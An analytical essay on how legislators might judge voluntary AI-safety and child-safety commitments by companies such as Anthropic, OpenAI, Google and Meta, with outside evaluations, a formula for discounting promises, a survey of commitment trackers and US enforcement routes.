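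Reports on new models have also come late. Under the White House commitments, companies were to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety tests they had run. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But people were already using the model, so the reason for publishing safety results already applied. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises with this release. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

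OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Wang and colleagues note that the text OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. GPT-4.1 arguably wasn't one, which supports OpenAI's defence. Google would have found that argument harder to make for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had presented as its most capable model.

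Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. The revised policy allowed six months between rounds, which the company said would avoid rushed testing. A company that writes its own rules can extend a deadline it has missed, though in this case the delay was minor and six months may well be a better interval.

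The February 2026 revision was much more important. Anthropic had originally committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. Under the new version, it no longer committed to doing so regardless of what others did. The revision also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public risk reports.

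Anthropic's reason was that its rivals would not stop. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not achieve the strongest security measures by itself.

The argument may be right, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time seemed to be approaching. Anyone who treated the 2023 policy as a substitute for a law would have lost its most important part in under two and a half years. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, which is more than OpenAI did with its computing pledge.

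### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

The risk reports gave outsiders something new to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of them several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low.

METR's access, and Anthropic's control over what it published, varied a good deal in the following months.

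| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Company data, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| 20 October | Dangerous behaviour by AI in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
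| 5 November | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact anything that was not already public |

The September terms come from METR's note on its independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and that they changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto can affect a reviewer even if the company never uses it, but METR at least told readers that the right existed.

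The November assessment was much more thorough. METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

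Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, so the speed of its research bears on whether it kept its promises. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

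METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

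This shows how much a reader of the public report could miss, though not that Anthropic broke its policy. A method like that of Wang and colleagues would have given the August report a point simply for existing. Only someone with access to both versions could have known that the private one was more doubtful.

Readers of METR's review similarly have to trust METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

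METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also ask for an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the report came out, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

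Anthropic voluntarily accepted METR's scrutiny, so its record looks worse in some respects than those of companies that nobody has examined in the same way. Comparing companies only by the number of published criticisms would therefore be unfair to Anthropic.

### The Joint Commitment so far

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026. Two weeks later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have published an account of how it was carrying out the commitment. Nearly ten weeks is a short time to hire an auditor and set up a board committee, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence about whether the companies were keeping the commitment.

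METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the outside assessment that the signatories promised. But it began almost seven weeks before the signing, and it mainly examined the pace of research rather than the company's controls. If Anthropic later lists this work as progress on the Joint Commitment, Anthropic will be crediting the pledge with something already under way. An outside audit at a signatory that had never had one would be much better evidence that the pledge changed what companies do.

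## How much weight to give a new commitment

On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates by which the six companies in the Joint Commitment would hire outside auditors and take four other steps. Nobody can know yet whether they will do it. A legislator can still make a rough estimate of what such a promise is worth, using what it contains and how similar promises turned out:

1. Split the promise into separate acts.
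2. Strike out whatever the company already does or already has to do.
3. For each act that remains, look for a deadline, someone who can verify it and a consequence.
4. Estimate the chance that the company will deliver, starting from the record of similar promises.
5. Estimate how long the measure will last.
6. Subtract any harm the promise does to the chances of a better law.

### Taking a promise apart

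An act here is something a company either has or hasn't done on a given date. Making teenagers' accounts private is an act, but "advancing privacy", a promise in the 2023 White House commitments, is not. The same sentence of the commitments promised to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for that because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If nobody can say what would break a promise, it's safest to give it no weight.

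The scope of a promise can matter as much as its verb. The promises companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. By September the White House had changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Checking which parts of a commitment are new takes some research. Older company posts show what a product already did, and foreign laws show what the company already has to do elsewhere. Some promises are irrelevant to the company that makes them. Several signatories of the White House commitments promised to protect model weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that these companies mostly don't develop models.

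A deadline for each remaining act lets people tell whether the company is late. Facebook's "a few months" for its Clear History tool was too vague for that. A verifier is anyone outside the company who can see whether it has acted. A researcher with a test account can check a default setting, but only someone the company lets in can check the security of model weights.

Companies most often leave out the consequence. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the 2023 commitments required companies to test their models for dangers but didn't explain how the results would affect a decision to release one. For instance, they didn't require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before that decision. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

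### Estimating delivery and duration

The record of similar promises is a better starting point for judging a new commitment than the tone of its announcement. The initial probabilities below are judgements based on the platform tests and AI commitments described above, and some depend on very few cases.

| Kind of act | Record so far | Starting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a set date | Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories published a safety framework on time | 55% |
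| Provide a working safety feature | 43 of 86 features worked in the 2026 tests of four platforms | 50% |
| Change a default setting | Instagram's private accounts for teenagers, from 2021, still worked in 2026 | 80%, from few cases |
| Stop users from mistreating one another | Every such feature failed in the 2026 tests | Under 10% |
| Accept a large cost later | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, and OpenAI dissolved the team for which it had announced a fifth of its computing power | 25%, from two cases |

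The company's history should raise or lower the estimate. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves.

If a company has kept all three of its similar past promises, that record is too short to justify a 100% estimate that it will keep a new one. A common correction adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives four out of five, or 80%.

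Duration is harder to estimate because few people have tested the same promise twice. One way is to guess the chance that the company drops the measure each year. If that chance is 10% at the end of every year, the measure will last an average of 4.1 years out of five, or about 0.8 of the period. At 30%, the average falls to 2.8 years. Delay also reduces coverage, since a tool that arrives 21 months into a five-year period can cover at most 65% of it.

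According to Wang and colleagues, the companies that signed the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. That is a sensible end point, but a company could argue that a weak new law had released it from its commitments.

The share of time a promise stays in force is the wrong measure for a few promises. Anthropic's promise to pause training lasted about 29 months, nearly half of a five-year period, but a promise like that should get credit only for the chance that it's still in force when a pause becomes necessary.

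### Putting numbers on it

The estimates combine into a simple product:

value = full benefit × additionality × chance kept × share of the period it lasts

The full benefit is what the act would achieve if it were entirely new, worked as described and lasted the whole period. The legislator can measure it in any unit, such as serious harms prevented, as long as the law is measured in the same unit. For an optional tool, the full benefit should include only the people likely to use it. For Snap's parental controls, that was under 1% of teenagers.

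Suppose a promise would have a full benefit of 10 over five years. Half of it is new, the company has an even chance of keeping it, and it should last four of the five years. Its value is

10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2

A legislator who took the announcement at face value would overestimate the commitment's worth by a factor of five. No single doubt lowers the estimate especially sharply, but the reductions multiply.

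The inputs are guesses, so the answer should be a range. If additionality and the chance of delivery could each be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the value is between about 0.7 and 3.9. This range is wide, but the calculation still helps people see where they disagree. For example, a lobbyist and a campaigner may agree that a company will keep its promise and disagree only about how much of it is new.

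The sum has to be done separately for each act. Suppose another promise consists of two acts, each with a full benefit of 5:

| Act | Full benefit | Additionality | Chance kept | Share of the period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep teenagers' accounts private, as now | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Detect and block abusive messages | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10 | | | | 0.6 |

This promise also averages 0.5 for additionality, 0.5 for chance of delivery and 0.8 of the period for duration, so multiplying the averages would again give 2, more than three times the correct value. The result is too high because the new part of the promise will probably fail, and the part most likely to be kept isn't new. Real announcements are often like this, because a company can most easily guarantee what it already does. A single score for the whole announcement would hide this problem.

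### Counting the effect on a bill

Suppose a promise is worth 2, and a bill that would be worth 30 has a 20% chance of passing. The promise is worth having if it has no downside, but it may make the much more valuable bill less likely to pass.

| Effect of the promise on the bill | Expected loss | Value of the promise | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls from 20% to 12% | 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
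| Chance falls from 20% to 16% | 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 |

Even if the company fully keeps its promise, the public is worse off if the promise lowers the bill's chance of passing by more than 2/30, or about 6.7 percentage points.

These sums slightly overstate the promise's value. If the bill passes and requires the same measures, the promise adds nothing, so its value counts only if the bill fails. With a 12% chance of passing, the promise is then worth 1.76 rather than 2, and the net loss grows from 0.4 to 0.64. With a 16% chance, the net gain shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48. The conclusion is the same in both cases, but a smaller net gain could become a net loss.

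A promise can do little harm by weakening a bill that has almost no chance of passing. If the bill's chance were only 5%, a promise that eliminated that chance would reduce the expected benefit by 1.5, and the promise would still be worth accepting by the simple calculation. But the relevant figure is the chance that the bill passes at any time while the promise is in effect. A bill that can't pass this year may return in the next Congress, when the promise could still be weakening the case for it.

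The promise may also change the bill's content. If legislators respond by removing a duty that accounts for a third of the bill's value, a bill worth 30 becomes one worth 20. At an unchanged 20% chance of passing, the bill's expected value falls by 2, which cancels out the promise's value. A promise can also help a bill, as happened with DuPont and CFCs. If a promise proves that a rule is affordable and raises the original bill's chance from 20% to 24%, it adds 1.2 to the bill's expected value.

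The size of the effect is the least certain number in the calculation. Experiments show that voluntary programmes can reduce support for stricter rules, but nobody has converted that into a change in a bill's chance of passing. Occasionally there is an explicit bargain, so legislators can at least identify the law they are giving up. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes how Germany's major industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled in return that it would not impose an energy tax. Where there is no such bargain, it makes more sense to calculate the break-even fall in a bill's chance of passing and ask whether a fall that large is plausible.

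### Whether timing should lower the estimate

A promise made the day before a vote is worth less only if companies keep such promises less often than other promises, though critics often discount it because of its date.

Suppose companies keep half of their promises, and that 40% of the kept promises and 60% of the broken ones fall inside event windows. Out of 100 promises, 20 kept ones and 30 broken ones would then fall inside the windows. A promise made near an event would therefore have a 40% chance of being kept instead of 50%, which lowers its value from 2 to 1.6. A promise made outside the windows would have a 60% chance.

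If half of the kept promises and half of the broken ones fell inside the windows, a promise's date would not help predict whether the company would keep it, even if companies timed every announcement carefully. Clustering shows that companies pay attention to the calendar, but a company that does so can still keep its promises.

Other evidence quickly outweighs the date. For example, if a promised default setting is simple, already live in another country and 90% likely to be delivered and last, the date would lower that probability only to about 86%, using the same 40% and 60% shares. Timing matters most when little else is known about a promise, and a legislator can usually learn more by asking for a deadline than by looking at when the promise was made.

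The only relevant evidence comes from the 2025 tests of Instagram, in which the five features announced just before a hearing or vote worked about as often as the rest. This result gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate because of a commitment's timing.

A promise made just before a bill's markup has more opportunity to change votes than the same promise made during a recess, so a legislator might reasonably expect it to hurt the bill more. A company that made the promise only to stop the bill may also drop it once the bill is dead. Such reversals are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

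An automatic penalty for suspicious dates would also be easy to avoid. If legislators discounted every promise made within seven days of a vote, companies could announce theirs on the eighth day. Worse, a company with a useful protection ready might hold it back until after the vote. A penalty for having no deadline would be much harder to avoid, because the company would have to set one.

### Evidence from early and late joiners

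Researchers have compared companies that joined a voluntary programme at the start with those that joined later. This comparison concerns timing within the programme rather than the legislative calendar, but it helps estimate which companies will keep their commitments.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

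The individual scores support that suspicion. Six of the first seven signatories were members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, signed just as early but scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. So the higher scores seem to come from being a large AI developer with plenty of published safety work, and signing early probably did little by itself.

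Delmas and Montes-Sancho had a better measure because they could look at pollution instead of documents. They studied Climate Challenge, a programme from 1995 to 2000 in which American electricity companies agreed with the US Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The industry had created it to head off climate legislation. Companies that joined near the start cut their emissions significantly more than companies that stayed out. Late joiners did no better than companies that stayed out, and over the whole programme participants did not differ significantly from the rest.

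Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' behaviour symbolic cooperation, in which a company signs and gets the credit but changes little. Climate Challenge had no way to punish this. They cite King and Lenox (2000), who studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators, yet they delivered the most. This suggests that companies can keep promises they make under pressure. But the early joiners had also invested more in environmental improvements before joining, so some of their later cuts may already have been on the way. If so, they were likely to deliver partly because they had promised some cuts they would have made anyway.

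Short and Toffel found that American industrial facilities were more likely to follow through on self-regulation when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities were also more likely to follow through when they had adopted self-regulation without an explicit threat of sanctions. Continuing oversight seems to help, while a promise made under a direct threat may be less reliable. It isn't clear whether a pending bill is more like oversight or a direct threat, because it puts pressure on a whole industry but doesn't threaten any one company with a penalty for what it has already done.

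Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's wish to behave well but can't replace enforcement. A legislator therefore has reason to give the same promise more weight in a country where a regulator already inspects the company than in one where nobody does.

All of these results are about groups of companies, and the environmental ones are about a different kind of business, so they can't justify certainty about any one company. They do justify changing an estimate somewhat, perhaps from 50% to 40% for a company that joins a pledge late and has a poor record.

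### Applying the checklist to the Joint Commitment

The September text of the Joint Commitment had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the new dates emerged when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force on AI. The table splits the promise into its five acts. The last two columns contain an assessment of each act and are not part of the agreement.

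| Act | Deadline | How much is new | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Probably little at companies that already test their models for dangers | That a team exists, though not how much power it has |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A good deal at most signatories, less at Anthropic, which already works with METR | The hire, if the company names the auditor |
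| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Some, though published safety frameworks cover similar ground | The roadmap itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Hard to tell from outside | Very little, unless the auditor reports on them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Depends on the company's existing board committees | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

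The deadlines are an improvement, and they are soon enough to be useful. But the companies have promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its promise. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The agreement is weakest on consequences, because it remains voluntary. Asked in September why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", Roll Call reported. The task force took a sterner tone in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning could matter if officials followed it with an investigation or the loss of a government contract, but until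 they do, a company faces no penalty for ignoring it.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, offered the friendliest assessment. Londono called the Joint Commitment an innovative solution that charts a path toward a standard for self-regulation. The December dates partly support this view, because the promise became more specific within about nine weeks without a new law.

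Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also welcomed the commitment to independent oversight but thought it had a major gap. The text doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One company could hire a qualified auditor with broad access, another could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do it, but the objection is still a good one because anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing.

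Even a company that wants a rigorous audit may struggle to get one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined a different proposal for AI rules, found that third-party audits depended on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take several years to create. An auditor hired by 31 December would therefore start work before the profession had agreed on its methods.

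Other critics object to relying on self-regulation at all. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Senator Schatz doubted that companies preparing to sell shares would restrain themselves. If they are right, better definitions and earlier deadlines wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a thorough audit could delay a valuable product.

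Cato and these critics disagree largely about what the audits will turn into. Suppose a thorough audit by a firm free to report bad news has a full benefit of 10, an additionality of 0.8 and a duration of 0.8 of the period, and the company has a 90% chance of hiring an auditor on time. The company has promised only to hire someone, so the commitment's value also depends on the share of hires that lead to an audit of that quality. If all of them do, the value is 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 5.8. If only one in five does and the other four achieve nothing, it falls to about 1.2. Londono's optimism would be justified if the share were much higher than one in five, but the published terms do not ensure that.

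The weight given to the commitment should also depend on its effect on legislation. It probably did little harm to Warner's bill, since Cruz had his own reasons for blocking it. It could do more harm to a bill in the next Congress, especially if the Speaker keeps citing the commitment as a reason to wait. But a law that required audits would need experienced auditors, and if the Joint Commitment pays for the first few years of their training, it could make such a law easier to pass and more effective.

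For now, the Joint Commitment deserves some weight, mostly because of the auditors, but not nearly enough to replace a law like Warner's. We should know more by February. A named auditor with a published scope and a promise to release findings would justify giving it much more weight, but a press release saying the company had "engaged an external partner" would not.

### Whether discounting discourages promises

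If legislators discount every promise by 80%, companies may decide there is no point in making any. This objection to discounting has some merit, because some of the lost promises would have been worth having.

But the discount isn't the same for every promise, and the company controls much of it. Take the promise worth 2 and suppose that the company adds a deadline and lets a credible outsider check the result. If that raises the chance of delivery from 0.5 to 0.8 and the duration from 0.8 to 0.9 of the period, the value becomes

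10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6

The company earns almost twice as much credit for the same act. If legislators gave every announcement full credit, the company would get 10 either way and have no political reason to accept the deadline or the outsider. Taking promises at face value therefore discourages good promises more than discounting does, because a careful company gets no more credit than one that publishes a vague blog post the night before a hearing.

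A discount can also shrink with time. A legislator who gives a promise a value of 2 today can raise that value once the company has delivered and the measure has worked for a year. The company's next promise will also start from a higher estimate because of its good record. A new company has no record, so it may have to offer stronger evidence at the outset than an established rival would.

Companies also have reasons to make promises besides winning over legislators. Parents, advertisers, courts and foreign regulators all influenced the announcements of the past decade, and OpenAI and Character.AI would still have faced lawsuits if the Senate had been sceptical of their promises.

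The discount needs to be accurate. A legislator who assumes that every promise is worthless will reject some that would have protected people while a bill was stuck, and will have no way to tell a serious company from the others. In the 2026 tests, half of the platforms' safety features worked, so assuming that none did would have been about as wrong as believing every announcement.

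## How to track commitments and make them enforceable

A legislator who wants to judge a company by its past promises needs a record of them. Several organisations keep partial records, but nobody keeps a complete one. A few laws in the United States and Europe already let an authority act on a broken promise.

### The trackers that exist now

The Seoul Commitment Tracker covers a single joint pledge, in which 16 companies promised safety frameworks in May 2024. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, used the tracker to grade those companies and announced the grades nine days after the deadline. The grades are now almost two years old and came before xAI's final framework and before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, so they are a poor guide to the companies today.

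METR collects the frameworks and compares their contents. Its December 2025 comparison covered twelve companies. The collection is useful for finding out what a company has promised to do, but not for checking whether it has done so.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, so a company's overall grade can change while its promises stay the same. The experts choose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI rules, which is a reason to read the evidence behind a grade before quoting it.

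Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025, but the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Two official collections rely on what companies report about themselves. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI, which the G7 agreed in 2023. The Transparency Centre for the EU's disinformation code holds reports from platforms and other signatories. X left that code in 2023, so its reports stop that year.

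Other trackers monitor changes in wording. Open Terms Archive has checked documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms and includes safety frameworks. People still need to review its alerts, because it recently rated an update that put a new company name on xAI's terms of service as "high" and Anthropic's restructured usage policy as only "medium".

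| Tracker | Coverage | Evidence | Updates | Dates and changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project) | 16 companies | Published frameworks | Grades from February 2025 | Checks the deadline; grades the text |
| Safety framework collection (METR) | 12 companies in December 2025 | The frameworks | Occasional comparisons | Links to the documents |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Nine companies | Public documents and a survey | About every six months | Describes some weakened promises; no log of edits |
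| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford and other universities) | 13 companies in 2025 | Company disclosures | Editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | A score for each edition |
| Hiroshima reporting (OECD) | Companies that volunteer | Their own answers | Periodic reports since 2025 | Dated reports |
| Transparency Centre (EU disinformation code) | Signatories | Their own reports | Every six months for the largest platforms | Dated reports |
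| Generative AI collection (Open Terms Archive) | 56 documents from 12 services | The documents | Twice a day | Both |
| AI governance observatory (ConductAtlas) | 59 AI platforms | The documents | Whenever it detects a change | Both |

Some records are no longer updated. The scoring of the 2023 White House commitments used documents up to the end of 2024, and nobody appears to have continued it. The progress reports on the election accord ended with the elections it covered.

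Trackers that record wording changes are more useful than scorecards for studying timing. Checking a document twice a day can date an edit to within about 12 hours, whereas half-yearly grades can't show whether anything changed in the week of a hearing. OpenAI's grade, for example, fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. None of the eight trackers appears to record the nearest legislative event, and a crawler that follows existing documents will miss promises companies make in new blog posts or testimony.

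### A record that could answer the timing question

A useful record has one entry for each act by each company. Each entry should include the exact text, an archived copy, the date, any host, the nearest legislative event, the deadline, the test, the result and any later edits. The entry below covers xAI's promise at Seoul.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | xAI |
| Exact text | The key words are "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" |
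| Archived copy | AGORA's copy of 22 September 2024 |
| Date of promise | 21 May 2024 |
| Host | The UK and South Korean governments, which set the date |
| Nearest legislative event | Same day: EU governments approved the AI Act, and California's Senate passed an AI safety bill |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025 |
| Test | Was a final framework that covered the company's current models public on that date? |
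| Result | Missed. xAI had published a draft that applied only to future models |
| Later edits | xAI promised a revision within three months, missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025 |

The archived copy matters because the official page has changed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, preserves the text as it stood that September. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, officials added more companies to the list on the UK government's page of the same title (2024). Anyone who first opened the page after that could have mistaken the newcomers for original signatories. AGORA's database also shows why promises need a tracking system designed for them. It labels the Seoul text "proposed" and not yet enacted, which makes sense for a bill but doesn't show whether the companies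 kept their commitments.

Whoever records a promise should, on the same day, write the test for whether it has been kept. If researchers write the test after the deadline, they will be tempted to fit it to what the company did. The result depends on the test. Nine of the 16 companies published a framework on time, but The Midas Project found that ten had left at least one part of the commitment unfulfilled. Those ten include the six companies that had published nothing and xAI, which had only a draft, so three of the nine published frameworks must have fallen short.

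Someone who doesn't know what the promise contained should record the nearest legislative event, including when it happened and when it became public. Researchers can use the host field to exclude Seoul from the main test.

Wood proposed much of this for child-safety features in 2024, after finding that some company announcements had no date and others didn't say where a change applied. He recommended that the European Commission and Ofcom explore a public "child online safety tracking database". Each company would also provide a single website listing its changes by date, in a machine-readable format so that software could collect the entries. Companies would confirm which countries each change covered and keep that information up to date.

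Wood wanted regulators to begin with guidance and make the company log a legal duty if guidance proved insufficient. That order seems sensible, though few companies had answered his own requests for information, so guidance alone may not achieve much. Two EU databases offer working models. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain decisions to remove or restrict content and send those explanations to a public database. The other database holds platforms' terms and conditions. Other software can reuse the data from both.

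The company log would also help researchers calculate a base rate, because it would include changes that reporters missed. It would be more useful if it also recorded whether a feature is on by default and when the company withdrew it. A company's log of its own changes still needs checking. For example, Take a Break stayed on Meta's list of safety features after testers could no longer find it in the app.

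### US deception law

A record can embarrass a company, but a legal hook can force it to act. The oldest American one is the ban on deceiving consumers. It usually works like this:

1. A company tells consumers something about its product.
2. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finds evidence that the statement was likely to mislead people acting reasonably.
3. The FTC also has to show that the statement was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose or did.
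4. The commissioners vote to bring a complaint. Many companies settle and accept an order, which typically lasts 20 years.
5. If the company breaks the order, it can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

Snapchat went through the first four steps. The company told users that photos and videos they sent would disappear after a few seconds. Recipients could keep them in several ways, such as by opening them in another company's app. The FTC said Snapchat kept making the claim after a security researcher warned it about this. The FTC announced a complaint and a proposed settlement in May 2014 and made the order final that December. Snapchat paid no federal fine, but it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy protections and submit to 20 years of independent monitoring.

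Facebook reached the fifth step. It accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The 2019 settlement required an independent assessor and an independent privacy committee of the board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Six AI companies voluntarily accepted a similar structure in September 2026, except that a court could enforce Facebook's version.

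Deception law suits some commitments much better than others. Instagram's promise to stop adults from starting chats with teenagers is a clear statement about a product, and a parent might well rely on it. A promise to the White House about protecting model weights is harder to enforce this way, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. A change of mind isn't automatically deception either. If OpenAI meant to give a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence and later decided against it, a regulator would have to show that the original statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, or that the company kept repeating it afterwards.

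The President appoints the FTC's commissioners, so the agency may be unwilling to bring such cases under an administration that prefers self-regulation. State attorneys general can act without the FTC by enforcing their own states' consumer laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. Maryland's attorney general obtained $100,000 from Snapchat in 2014 over much the same claims.

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what the state's attorney general called the first such suit by a state (Fortune, 2026). Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and misleading users about ChatGPT's dangers. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies partly on the state's deceptive practices law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. These are accusations, and they concern hidden risks more than any particular pledge. But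 if the legal theory succeeds, companies will face more legal risk when they make reassuring statements about safety in any state with a similar law.

### California's law on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was written to cover safety frameworks. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

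Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary document binding, though the company still decides most of its content. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and must not make misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

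According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules because legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leave people exposed if they wait. The report is favorable to the law, and several contributors have since taken jobs at AI companies or in California's government. The report also acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

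A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a commitment that a company wrote itself. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. Outsiders could not easily disprove this reading, because OpenAI had written the rule and was also interpreting it.

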